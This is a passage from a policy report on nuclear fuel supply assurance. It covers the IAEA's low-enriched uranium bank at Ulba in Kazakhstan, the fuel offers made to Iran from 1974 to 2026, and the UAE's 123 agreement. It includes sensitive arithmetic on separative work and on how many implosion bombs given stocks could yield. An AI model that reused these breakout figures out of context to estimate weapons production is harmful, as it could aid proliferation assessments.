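Only the second row describes a full cylinder, so the 90 tonnes is very probably the weight of the uranium, and the hexafluoride weighs about 133 tonnes. (Rauf gives a cylinder's capacity as about 62 kilograms, which must be a mistake, since 60 such cylinders would hold less than 4 tonnes.) However, the Agency says that the stock could power a large city for three years, which fits 61 tonnes of uranium better than 90. At Holdren's rate of 20 tonnes a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, 61 tonnes would last three years and 90 tonnes four and a half. But the Agency may be counting three yearly refuellings.

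Jawerth, in the Agency article *Fully Stocked and Operational*, equates the 90 tonnes with one complete core of a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, or three reloads, which allows 30 tonnes for each reload. Recent production figures suggest that a reload needs a little less. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Fuel Assemblies among the Country's Top-10 Export Commodities* (2026) reports that a factory at Ulba made 471 fuel assemblies containing 214.7 tonnes of uranium in 2025, or about 456 kilograms each. A common 1,000-megawatt design holds 157 assemblies, and replacing a third of them would take about 24 tonnes. The bank could therefore supply between three and nearly four reloads. If it held only 61 tonnes of uranium, it could supply two, or at most two and a half.

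The host agreement allows the bank to hold uranium enriched up to a nominal 4.95%. A fabricator can dilute the uranium for a reactor that needs a lower enrichment, but a reactor designed for fuel above 5% could not use it.

### Who can buy, and on what terms

The IAEA's *Use of LEU Stored at the Bank* requires the buyer to be an IAEA member and to pass the same safeguards tests as a customer of the Angarsk reserve.

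Exceptional circumstances affecting the availability or transfer of LEU must also have disrupted its supply to a nuclear power plant. A research reactor does not qualify. The state must have failed to get LEU from the market, from another government or by any other means. NTI adds that the cause must be neither technical nor commercial. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, spoke of a "non-commercial disruption" in the IAEA's *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*. The published criteria do not include those words, so the Director General may have some room to judge a case such as a war that closes a shipping route.

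The Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed, but the Board does not vote on the sale. The Board could still exclude a buyer indirectly by taking up a question about that state's safeguards.

The buyer pays the full cost of replacing what it takes. To replace a 30-tonne reload at 4.95%, with tails of 0.25%, the Agency would need about 306 tonnes of natural uranium and 235,000 SWU. In 2015 Rauf expected the whole stock, with cylinders and delivery, to cost at least $130 million, which works out at about $43 million a reload. The buyer would pay the price at the time of the crisis, which the crisis might have raised, so the bank protects a state against running out of uranium but not against high prices.

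The model contract restricts the uranium to the power plant whose supply has failed, and the buyer needs the Agency's agreement to enrich it further, export it or reprocess the used fuel. Some American agreements also require the Additional Protocol and a promise to forgo enrichment, so Rauf goes too far in calling the bank's terms stricter than any national export controls. By Holdren's figures, a buyer with centrifuges could enrich a 30-tonne reload to produce uranium for about 60 implosion bombs.

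The bank has no fuel factory and no contract with one, so the buyer must find its own fabricator. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists an assured supply of nuclear fuel, "not only LEU", among its requirements for such schemes.

### From a cut-off to a loaded reactor

Suppose a state has one 1,000-megawatt reactor and replaces a third of its fuel every 18 months. Its supplier's government stops deliveries over a border dispute, and no other supplier will replace them. The state has a clean safeguards record and needs 30 tonnes of uranium, which fills 20 of the bank's cylinders. The periods marked "assumed" in this timetable are plausible guesses.

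| Step | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Look for another seller, then apply to the Agency | The state | 2 months (assumed) |
| Check the request, sign the supply agreement and take payment | The Director General and the state | 2 months (assumed) |
| Notify Kazakhstan of the export | The Agency | 3 months |
| Move the cylinders from Ulba to a fabricator abroad | The state | At least 1 month |
| Make the fuel assemblies and ship them to the reactor | The fabricator | 6 months (assumed) |

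The whole process takes about 14 months. The host agreement requires the Agency to send Kazakhstan a list of goods at least 90 days before exporting them, and details of the transport and exit point at least 30 days before. The Agency could save time by sending the list while it is still checking the request. The requesting state becomes the owner at Ulba and from then on is responsible for transport and for any nuclear accident. The estimate of the journey time comes from Orano's delivery, which took just over four weeks in the other direction.

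If the cut-off comes just after refuelling, the new fuel arrives with four months to spare. If it comes halfway through the cycle, the reactor stands idle for about five months. The state could avoid that by keeping a spare reload of finished assemblies beside the reactor. It would have to pay for the fuel in advance, but no one could withhold the assemblies, and the bank would have time to provide the following reload.

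Fabrication is the step most likely to fail. If the company that stopped deliveries also made the fuel assemblies, another fabricator would have to design, test and license a replacement, which can take years. Until then, the state would own 20 cylinders of uranium that its reactor could not use. The factory at Ulba could help if it already made assemblies of the design the reactor used. Its output in 2025 contained more than twice as much uranium as the bank holds. The hexafluoride would not have to leave the site, but the finished assemblies would still have to leave Kazakhstan.

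### The route through Russia or China

Kazakhstan has no ocean port, and the nearest, St Petersburg, is several thousand kilometres away by rail. Orano's cylinders came in through Russia. The IAEA and Rosatom signed a transit agreement in June 2015 that obliges Rosatom to move the bank's uranium safely and on time. According to Rauf, the cargo is immune from interference, restrictions and tax on Russian territory. The IAEA has also signed a transit agreement with China, which gives it a second route out of Kazakhstan.

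Russia and China both sell enrichment, and either could be the supplier that had cut the customer off. If it were Russia, it would have to let the replacement uranium cross its territory, which would weaken its own pressure on the customer. Refusing would breach the agreement, but the Agency could do little to get a blocked shipment moving. The route through China reduces this risk, unless China sided with Russia or had its own dispute with the customer. It is also less proven, because the one delivery from overseas came through Russia.

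The Agency can choose which of Kazakhstan's neighbours to ship uranium through, a choice it does not have at Angarsk. A bank in a country with its own seaport would have been easier to defend as independent, but no such country volunteered to host it.

### Running costs

The bank is cheap to run. *The Agency’s Financial Statements for 2024* (2025) put the bank's expenses at €0.67 million in 2024 and €0.62 million in 2023. Staff costs made up nearly half of each total. The fund earned €0.64 million from its investments in 2024, which almost covered that year's expenses.

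These figures leave out what Kazakhstan spends. Under the host agreement, it pays for electricity, heating, offices and local staff, and charges the Agency one euro a year for storage. The accounts also leave out the return donors could have earned on the money tied up in uranium. At an illustrative rate of 3% a year, $130 million would earn $3.9 million annually, several times the bank's running costs.

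In 2015 the IAEA said that the donations would cover the first ten years of operation. Jawerth later wrote that the original pledges of $150 million would cover setting up the bank and running it until 2036. The Agency has to recertify the cylinders at set intervals to keep them fit for international transport.

The bank's net assets nevertheless fell by €7.7 million in 2024, to €71.6 million. The Agency attributes the fall to a decrease in cash. Running costs cannot explain it, because the fund had a small surplus that year. The Agency recorded €10 million in refunds and transfers of earlier donations across all its funds, so the most likely explanation is that some of the bank's money was returned to a donor or moved to another purpose.

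### No withdrawals

No state has drawn on the bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the Ulba plant, no one had asked to use the reserve since December 2019. The accounts also show no income from sales in 2023 or 2024, and neither the Agency nor Kazakhstan has announced a request since.

The bank's supporters can fairly say that insurance is worth having even if it is never used. An Agency memo written before the vote called the bank "designed to be used rarely". The bank might also prevent supply cutoffs, because a supplier gains less from cutting off a customer that can get uranium for three more reloads from the bank.

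The other reading is that no country needed the bank. The World Nuclear Association argues that the market can handle any technical or economic disruption, which leaves only political disruptions for a reserve to cover. The market has coped with some of those too. Ukraine could not have qualified for the bank after 2022 while Urenco was willing to sell to it, and the same would have been true of the West German utilities in 1979. India could not have used the bank for Tarapur either, because it refused full-scope safeguards.

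To qualify, a state must be acceptable to the Board but unable to buy low-enriched uranium from anyone. Few states meet both conditions, because enrichment companies compete for customers, and a government that all of them refuse is likely to have a safeguards dispute too.

The rules therefore make it likely that the bank will go unused, whether or not it reassures anyone. States do not sign up in advance or pay a premium, so demand for the bank cannot be measured by counting buyers, as it can for ordinary insurance. The bank's size also limits how much reassurance it can offer. Rauf counts more than 380 reloads a year on the world market. If the suppliers of a tenth of them stopped at once, about 38 reactors would need fuel, and the bank could refuel three or four.

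## Fuel offers to Iran, 1974 to 2026

Governments have probably offered more fuel to Iran than to any other state in return for limits on enrichment. None of it was to come from the bank in Kazakhstan, whose rules exclude a state with an open safeguards dispute, so diplomats designed each offer separately. Iran accepted foreign fuel several times and once accepted tight limits on its centrifuges, but it never agreed to give up the centrifuges in return for fuel.

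### Eurodif and the cut-offs after 1979

In 1974 the Shah's government planned to build about 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power within 20 years. To fuel it, Iran lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion towards the Eurodif enrichment plant and bought 40% of a Franco-Iranian company that owned a quarter of Eurodif. This entitled Iran to a tenth of the plant's output. The plant's full capacity was 10.8 million SWU a year, and a tenth of that would have fuelled seven reactors of the kind in Holdren's example.

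After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled most of the nuclear programme and stopped paying Eurodif, which won a court order in Paris freezing the loan. When Iran changed its mind and asked for uranium, France refused to deliver any. The two governments settled in 1991, and France repaid about $1.6 billion, including interest. Iran kept its shares but had no right to the uranium.

Iranian officials cite Eurodif as proof that owning part of a foreign plant guarantees nothing. France could reply that Iran broke the contract first. The dispute began over money but continued while France was arming Iraq in its war against Iran. A guarantor that covered only political cut-offs would therefore have found it hard to decide whether this dispute qualified.

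Other suppliers left in the same years. The United States had provided the Tehran Research Reactor and its first fuel through the IAEA in 1967. It stopped supplying fuel after the revolution, although Iran says it had already paid for more. A West German company abandoned two half-built power reactors at Bushehr when Iran stopped paying, and the West German government would not let the company return during the Iran-Iraq War. Argentina converted the research reactor from 90% to 20% enriched fuel and supplied a new load in 1993. But American pressure helped persuade Argentina and China to drop sales of fuel-cycle equipment to Iran during the 1990s.

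### The Russian venture and a five-year reserve

In August 2005, two years after inspectors first visited Natanz, Britain, France and Germany offered Iran an assured supply of fuel if it made a binding promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. Iran called the offer an insult and restarted its uranium conversion plant within days. The following month President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told the United Nations that foreign companies and governments could become partners in enrichment inside Iran.

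Russia proposed a compromise in which Iran would convert its own uranium to gas and a joint company would enrich it on Russian soil. Iran would help finance and manage the company but have no access to the centrifuges. In February 2006 Iran accepted this in principle, but it insisted on continuing small-scale enrichment at home, which it called research. The United States and the Europeans would not allow even that, because a small cascade was all Iran needed to master the technology. By then the IAEA's Board had reported Iran to the Security Council, and in March Iran's foreign ministry said that the Russian proposal was no longer on its agenda.

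That June the five permanent members of the Council and Germany made a fuller offer. It included legally binding fuel guarantees, a place in the Russian venture, new light-water reactors, and a reserve of up to five years' fuel for Iran alone, under IAEA supervision. For one 1,000-megawatt reactor, five years' supply is about 100 tonnes of LEU, slightly more than the Kazakhstan bank now holds for the whole world. The offer required Iran to suspend enrichment before talks could start. Iran replied in August that it was ready for serious negotiations but would not suspend first. It had halted enrichment from late 2003 while it negotiated with the Europeans, and thought it had gained nothing by doing so.

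The fuel reserve offered in 2006 addressed the fear of a supply cut-off more directly than any earlier offer, so Iran's refusal is evidence that it wanted more than fuel. The evidence is limited because the six governments that made the offer would have controlled most of the supply and were preparing sanctions at the time.

### Russian fuel for Bushehr

Russia agreed in 1995 to finish one of the Bushehr reactors. Under a 2005 agreement, it would supply the fuel and take it back after use, so Iran would not need to enrich uranium for Bushehr and would keep no plutonium from it. Russia held back the first load for much of 2007, officially over late payments, although many observers suspected it was also pressuring Iran over enrichment. It delivered 82 tonnes over several weeks starting that December, and the reactor joined the grid in 2011.

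When Russia delivered the first fuel for Bushehr, President George W. Bush said that Iran no longer needed to learn how to enrich uranium. Iranian officials replied that they would need their own fuel for another power station, planned at Darkhovin. That station had not been built, and the enrichment plant at Natanz was too small to fuel even Bushehr. Iran's first centrifuges each delivered about 1 SWU a year at best, so fuelling a 1,000-megawatt reactor would have taken nearly 150,000 of them, and Natanz was designed for about 50,000.

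Iran was willing to rely on Russian fuel for Bushehr, its only power reactor, but it treated that fuel as a supplement to its own enrichment programme rather than a substitute for it.

### The swap of 2009 and the Tehran Declaration

By 2009 the Argentine fuel for the research reactor was running out, and the IAEA passed Iran's request for more to governments that could help. At talks in Vienna in October, ElBaradei drafted a swap. Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of its LEU, about three-quarters of its stock, to Russia by the end of the year. Russia would enrich the uranium to nearly 20%, France would make it into about 120 kilograms of fuel, and Iran would receive it about a year later.

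Both sides could have gained from the swap. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) puts the reactor's needs at 5 to 7 kilograms a year, so the swap would have supplied it for at least 17 years. For the United States, the swap would have reduced Iran's stock below the amount needed for a bomb, at least until enrichment at Natanz made up the difference.

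Iran's negotiators accepted the draft, but politicians of several factions attacked it at home. Critics pointed out that Iran would surrender its uranium first and then wait a year for fuel from France, which had refused it Eurodif's uranium. The government then asked to exchange the uranium in batches, on Iranian soil, and to hand over each batch only when fuel arrived. The Americans saw little point in a simultaneous exchange, because Iran would keep most of its stock during the year when the swap was meant to reduce the risk. Iran began enriching to nearly 20% in February 2010.

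Brazil and Turkey revived the plan that May with the Tehran Declaration. Iran would deposit 1,200 kilograms of uranium in Turkey, under IAEA observation, and would still own it. If the fuel did not arrive within a year, Turkey would return the uranium if Iran asked. Making Turkey a custodian met Iran's main objection. In a letter to Brazil's president weeks earlier, President Barack Obama had described a Turkish deposit as a possible compromise.

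The United States, France and Russia nevertheless rejected the declaration. Iran's LEU stock had grown by about half since October, so the same deposit would now leave it with roughly enough for a bomb, and the declaration did not stop the new enrichment to 20%. On 9 June the Security Council adopted further sanctions, with Brazil and Turkey voting against. The figures supported the objections, but Iran could now say that it had accepted terms close to the original ones and received sanctions instead of fuel. It went on to make the fuel itself.

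### The 2015 deal

The nuclear deal of July 2015 succeeded where the fuel offers had failed because it let Iran keep enriching. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kilograms of LEU in gas form, and that for ten years it would run only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges. In return, other governments lifted most nuclear sanctions.

Five thousand such centrifuges could meet less than 4% of Bushehr's needs. By Holdren's figures, they could make enough weapons-grade uranium for an implosion bomb from natural uranium in about a year. So Iran bargained hard for a plant that was almost useless as a source of fuel. Its leaders may have valued it as a way to keep open the option of building a bomb, a symbol of independence after years of sanctions, or something to expand later, and the deal suited all three motives.

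In December 2015 Iran also sent more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in exchange for natural uranium, some of which came from Kazakhstan. President Donald Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018, while Iran was complying with it. A year later his administration threatened sanctions on anyone who helped Iran export enriched uranium, which ended the exports that had kept its stockpile under the deal's limit. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%.

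### A consortium without a site

Talks resumed in 2025. On 31 May Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent Iran a written proposal, based on an Omani idea, for a consortium of countries in the region to enrich uranium for civil use, monitored by the IAEA and the United States. According to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025), the main open question was the location of the enrichment plant, which Washington wanted outside Iran.

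Iran was willing to join a consortium if the plant was on its own soil. Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, argued that power stations were useless to a country that had to ask the United States for fuel. Both governments could call their proposals multinational, but they disagreed about where the plant should be. From Iran's point of view, a plant abroad would repeat Eurodif. A plant in Iran would have foreign partners who could raise the alarm if the government seized it, but the centrifuges and their operators would still be within reach of Iran's army.

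Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, while talks were under way, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later. Just before the attacks, according to IAEA figures that Davenport cites, Iran had 6,024 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 5%, 184 kilograms up to 20% and 441 kilograms up to 60%. By the formula for separative work, enriching uranium to 60% takes almost 98% of the work needed to enrich it to 90%. The 441 kilograms could yield about 290 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for between 11 and 12 bombs at 25 kilograms each.

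### Free fuel, for ten years or for good

Witkoff and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, met Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, three times in February 2026, with Oman mediating. At the last meeting, in Geneva on 26 February, the Americans offered Iran free fuel if it stopped enriching uranium. Two days later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

American accounts of the offer differ. The White House press secretary said that Iran would have had to dismantle its enrichment plants permanently in return for fuel, an end to sanctions, and a joint civil nuclear programme with American investment, according to Iran International's *Washington says Tehran rejected offer of nuclear cooperation before strikes* (2026). In March, Witkoff described the offer as free fuel for ten years without enrichment, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az's *В США заявили о возможности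 обеспечивать Иран ядерным топливом* (2026), which relayed a report by the Russian agency TASS. *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reports a third version, in which the Americans insisted that no part of a deal should expire.

These accounts may describe different parts of one package. The offer could have combined a ten-year halt with the permanent destruction of the existing plants, so that Iran would regain the right to enrich after ten years but would have to rebuild the plants first. Or the envoys may have mentioned a time limit in conversation that was not in their formal demands. The difference matters because Iran accepted temporary limits in 2015 but has always rejected permanent ones. No one has published a text of the offer.

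Araghchi refused. By Witkoff's account, he called free fuel "an assault on our dignity" and insisted on Iran's right to enrich.

### What Iran proposed instead

Iran brought its own proposal to Geneva, and accounts of it differ even more. The American envoys could read it but not take it away. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S., Iran wrap round of talks as Trump weighs diplomacy against strikes* relies on people familiar with the proposal. The Times of Israel's *US officials say diplomatic path was at dead end* (2026) relies on two senior American officials who briefed reporters after the war began. Q Radio's *Iran and US compromise over nuclear stockpile* quotes a person with knowledge of the talks, and Davenport spoke to officials who knew the proposal's contents.

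| Account | Pause in enrichment | Enrichment allowed | Existing stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | Three to five years for most of it | 1.5% during the pause, then a regional consortium | Stays in Iran |
| Faucon and colleagues | A period of years, as one option | 1.5%, or an Arab-Iranian consortium based in Iran | Stays in Iran |
| Davenport | Several years | Up to 20% for research reactors, with no build-up of enriched gas | Diluted |
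| The Times of Israel | Not described | A "needs-based" programme over ten years, at five times the 2015 limit | Handed to the United States |
| Q Radio | Not described | "Well below the 20% level" | Diluted, then made into fuel or exported |

Some of these differences may reflect successive stages, with 1.5% enrichment during a pause and 20% afterwards. The reports on the stockpile are harder to reconcile. A senior Iranian official told reporters after the meeting that Iran would not ship enriched uranium abroad or dismantle its sites.

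Uranium enriched to 1.5% would have had almost no practical use, since the Tehran reactor runs on 20% fuel and most power reactors need at least 3%. The purpose was presumably to let Iran say that it had never stopped enriching. The risk was fairly low, because enriching uranium to 1.5% takes only a little over a third of the work needed for a bomb.

The programme that would have followed the pause was far larger than research reactors require. Davenport reports that Iran wanted up to 30 cascades of advanced IR-6 centrifuges. If a cascade has about 170 machines and each delivers around 5 SWU a year, 30 cascades would produce about 25,000 SWU a year. Making the 7 kilograms of 20% uranium that the Tehran reactor needs each year takes less than 300 SWU. Iran said it would build more research reactors over ten years, but it has often announced reactors it never built. With that capacity, it could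 enrich enough natural uranium for about five implosion bombs a year.

### Refusal as evidence of intent

The American officials called their offer a test. They reasoned that if Iran wanted only medical isotopes and electricity, it would take the fuel and close its enrichment plants. When Iran refused, they concluded that it wanted to keep the means to make a bomb. Witkoff said he had realised that "all they really wanted to do was enrich". One of the officials told reporters that the Iranians had "twisted themselves into pretzels" to explain why enrichment was a matter of national right and pride.

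Davenport, who directs non-proliferation policy at the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, argues that the refusal revealed little because any experienced diplomat would have expected it. Iran had rejected every earlier deal that required zero enrichment. It also had reason to distrust the United States as a supplier, since Trump had left the 2015 deal and then bombed Iran during negotiations. Witkoff also did not explain how the United States would deliver the fuel. American exports would need a bilateral 123 agreement, which Congress could block, and supplying a reactor built in Iran could raise technical and liability problems. Supplying the fuel through the IAEA, as Washington had in 1967, might have avoided the need for a new bilateral agreement, but not the opposition in Congress.

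The more often a government with peaceful aims would also have refused, the weaker the refusal is as evidence that Iran wants the option of a bomb. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Iran wants that option, and that a government that wanted it would refuse the offer 95% of the time. If a peaceful government would refuse only 20% of the time, the refusal should raise the observer's estimate to 83%. But if it would refuse 80% of the time, because the supplier had bombed it eight months earlier, the estimate should rise only to 54%. The American officials assumed something like the first case, but Iran's record since 1979 makes the second more plausible.

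Davenport's other main criticism concerns the Tehran reactor. Witkoff said that Iran was using it to hide a stockpile, because it had enough fuel there for seven or eight years. The IAEA had openly reported this stock in May 2025. It consisted of 45.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, about two-fifths of what one bomb would require, already in fuel assemblies. To use it for a weapon, Iran would have had to turn it back into gas, and Israel had destroyed the plant that could do so. Witkoff also said, wrongly, that Iran enriched uranium at the reactor. The officials' claim that Iran wanted to produce seven times as much uranium as it needed for medicine may be a garbled reference to the seven-year fuel stock.

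Davenport had not seen the Iranian document either, and her organisation, the Arms Control Association, opposed the war. But she concedes that the proposal was too loose to be an effective barrier to a bomb, and calls it an opening offer. The better evidence for the American suspicion is the capacity Iran asked for and the uranium it had enriched to 60%, for which it had little civil use. These suggest that Iran wanted the ability to build a weapon, but not that it had decided to build one. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said in March that the Agency saw no structured weapons programme, and the US director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran had not tried to rebuild its enrichment capability since the strikes of June 2025.

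### From a ban to a suspension

After an initial ceasefire in early April, the American position moved towards Iran's. At talks in Islamabad that month, the United States asked for a 20-year moratorium on enrichment, and Iran answered with a "single digit" number of years, according to Axios' *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026). *US proposes 20-year ban on Iran's nuclear enrichment*, by Sanger and Pager, gives Iran's figure as five and notes that a suspension would let Iran say it had not permanently given up its right to enrich. In May Trump said publicly that 20 years would be enough, and in June he suggested he would accept 15.

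In this bargaining, the two governments argued about how long a halt should last and what would happen to the uranium Iran already had, and they hardly discussed fuel.

### Who would hold the stockpile

In late May Grossi said that Kazakhstan was willing to take Iran's most highly enriched uranium if there was a deal. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had told him this in Astana that week, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). Kazakhstan already hosts the fuel bank, but its agreement with the IAEA limits the bank to uranium enriched to about 4.95%. Uranium enriched to 60% would need a different store and tighter security, unless it was diluted first.

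Davenport (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, suggested diluting Iran's enriched uranium to below 5% inside the country, under IAEA supervision, and then shipping it to the bank, selling it, or storing it above ground where inspectors could watch it. Mixing 441 kilograms at 60% with natural uranium would give about 6.9 tonnes at 4.5%, enough to fill five of the bank's cylinders and run a 1,000-megawatt reactor for about four months. If Iran transferred the uranium to the Agency, it would become the first country to give the bank material instead of money, the kind of contribution Article IX envisaged in 1956.

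Russia was the other possible custodian of Iran's enriched uranium. The Kyiv Independent's *US not planning to send Iran's enriched uranium to Russia* reports that Vice President JD Vance had no plan in May to send it there but would not rule it out. It also cites a report by the Saudi outlet Al Arabiya that Iran had offered to send Russia 400 kilograms.

Iran's leadership was moving away from sending the uranium abroad. *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal* (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, believed doing so would leave Iran more exposed to attack. That argument treats the stockpile as a deterrent or bargaining counter, valuable for what Iran might do with it, rather than as reactor fuel.

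On 17 June Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a memorandum to end the war. Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) gives the wording as an American official read it to reporters. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. The two sides would agree on how to deal with the enriched uranium, "with the minimum methodology to be down-blending on site" under the IAEA. They would also discuss enrichment and Iran's "nuclear needs", and try to reach a final deal within 60 days. The memorandum provided for a reconstruction plan of at least $300 billion but did not mention a fuel supply.

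The word "minimum" left open where the diluted uranium would go. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Trump still appeared to want it shipped abroad, while Iran wanted to keep it. Dilution helps considerably even if the uranium stays in Iran, because producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium takes about 116 SWU from 60% material and nearly 1,600 from 4.5% material, almost 14 times as much work. But dilution doesn't remove the uranium-235, so a country with enough centrifuges could enrich the material again. If Iran stopped enriching and dismantled its centrifuges, it would matter much less which country held the diluted stock.

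### September to November 2026

The ceasefire broke down within two weeks of the signing, and the 60 days passed without a final deal. On 6 September the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said there might never be a nuclear agreement, according to ABC News' *Energy Secretary says 'there may not be' a nuclear agreement with Iran* (2026). A week later he revived the fuel offer, telling Bloomberg that the United States could supply Iran with fuel from abroad if Iran gave up its centrifuges. The Russian state outlet Vesti.ru's *В Минэнерго США допустили поставки ядерного топлива Ирану* (2026) reports his remarks, which gave no price or period, and adds that he did not expect a deal soon.

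In October, Vance told Bogage that Iran had to make a "meaningful" reduction in its enrichment capacity (*Exclusive-In interview, US Vice President Vance says Iran must cut enrichment*, 2026). According to Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026), it was unclear whether he was retreating from zero enrichment or describing a first step.

On 11 November Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, ruled out foreign custody, saying that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of enriched material from the country and had told Moscow so (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). Inspectors still could not establish how much of the 60% uranium had survived the bombing, or where it was. By 21 November negotiations had stalled over the stockpile, and mediators were warning of renewed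 conflict (Webindia123, *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict*, 2026).

### Fuel, sanctions and prestige

Free fuel for the Tehran reactor would have been worth very little. A year's supply takes about 300 kilograms of natural uranium and 300 SWU, which would total about $90,000 before fabrication at an illustrative $150 for each kilogram and each SWU. Fuel for a power station would be worth much more, though still little compared with sanctions relief or the reconstruction plan in the June memorandum. Iran already bought Bushehr's fuel from Russia and had several years' supply for its research reactor, so the envoys were asking it to trade its most valuable bargaining asset for help with a need it had largely met.

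The case therefore provides good evidence that fuel alone will not persuade a government that already has centrifuges, has endured heavy sanctions over them, and has told its public that they are a national right. It provides much weaker evidence about a state that has not yet built a plant, because Iran already had centrifuges when the Europeans made their offer in 2005, and that offer and every later one would have required it to give up something it had. The case also cannot be used to separate Iran's motives. Fear of a fuel cut-off, prestige and a wish for latency would each have led Iran to reject zero enrichment, and each is consistent with its acceptance of limits in 2015, when it kept a small plant and gained sanctions relief.

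Delivering several years' supply of finished fuel assemblies to Iran before it closed any plant would be a clearer test of its fear of cut-offs. The five-year reserve offered in 2006 came closest, but its fuel would have been under international supervision, and Iran had to stop enriching before talks on it could begin. Iran had already given itself this kind of security on a small scale by keeping seven or eight years of fuel at the Tehran reactor. Witkoff took that stockpile as a sign of bad faith.

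## The UAE's renunciation of enrichment and the Saudi agreement, 2009 to 2026

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had neither centrifuges nor reactors when it promised in 2009 to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. Iran, by contrast, already had centrifuges when governments began offering it fuel in exchange for giving them up. The UAE now runs four large power reactors and buys their fuel abroad. In July 2026 the United States signed an agreement with neighbouring Saudi Arabia that does not require the same promise.

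### What a 123 agreement requires

A country needs a 123 agreement to import American reactors or fuel, and the law sets nine conditions for one (Arms Control Association, 2026). A partner without nuclear weapons must have full-scope safeguards. It must keep American supplies under permanent safeguards, protect them from theft, use them for no military purpose, and ask before passing them on. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand its supplies back. The partner also needs American consent to enrich or reprocess the material, and approval for any plutonium or HEU that comes from it. The last condition extends the others to material and plants that result from the cooperation.

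Most of these conditions apply to American supplies. A partner that mined its own uranium and enriched it in centrifuges of its own design would break none of them, provided it declared the plant and let inspectors in. The gold standard closes this gap by requiring the partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing, wherever the uranium or the machines come from. Members of Congress who use the term usually include the Additional Protocol in it.

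Some administrations followed the gold standard as a policy, but section 123 does not require it, as Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal* notes. The Additional Protocol has a firmer legal basis. Since the defence act for 2020, a president must report how an agreement with a state that has not implemented the Protocol would serve national security without contributing to proliferation before sending the agreement to Congress.

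### The UAE's promise and its escape clause

The UAE announced in April 2008 that it would forgo enrichment and reprocessing, because a small fleet of reactors could not justify the cost of an enrichment plant and the government wanted foreign companies and neighbours to trust the programme. The Bush administration signed a 123 agreement in January 2009, and the Obama administration renegotiated it to make the policy a binding obligation. World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* notes that the 2009 agreement prohibited domestic enrichment. If the UAE built an enrichment or reprocessing plant, the United States could end cooperation and ask for its supplies back. The UAE had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before American exports could begin, and it did so in 2010. It also banned enrichment and reprocessing in its own nuclear law.

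The agreement entered into force on 17 December 2009. Ten days later the UAE chose a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four reactors at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi. The Korean design was derived from an American one and still used American technology, so the sale depended on the 123 agreement. Renouncing enrichment therefore allowed the UAE to order a power station, a greater benefit than any fuel guarantee had offered a customer.

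In return, the United States promised the UAE terms no less favourable than those it gave any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If another such state gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement to match. The United States has to consult but does not have to agree, and an amendment that allowed enrichment would go before Congress.

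The UAE hinted at the clause's value in 2015, after the nuclear deal with Iran accepted Iranian enrichment. Ed Royce, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the UAE's ambassador had told him that the country no longer felt bound by its promise not to enrich uranium. The UAE's government said its position had not formally changed, and the country has built no enrichment plant.

### Fuel for Barakah

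Each of Barakah's four reactors has a gross capacity of about 1,400 megawatts. The first joined the grid in 2020 and the fourth entered commercial operation in 2024. The four reactors together generate about 40 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a quarter of the country's electricity.

In August 2012 the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation signed six contracts to cover the first 15 years of operation:

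| Company | Country | What it sold |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium One | Canada, under Russian control | Natural uranium |
| Rio Tinto | Britain | Natural uranium |
| ConverDyn | United States | Conversion |
| Urenco | Britain, Germany and the Netherlands | Enrichment |
| Areva (now Orano) | France | Uranium, conversion and enrichment |
| Tenex | Russia | Uranium, conversion and enrichment |

The corporation valued the contracts at about $3 billion and expected the fuel to generate up to 450 terawatt-hours, which works out at about two-thirds of a cent per kilowatt-hour. At least two companies supplied each stage of production through enrichment, so no single government could cut off the whole supply by refusing an export licence. If Russia stopped deliveries, Urenco and Areva could still enrich uranium for the plant, though they might need time to replace the Russian share.

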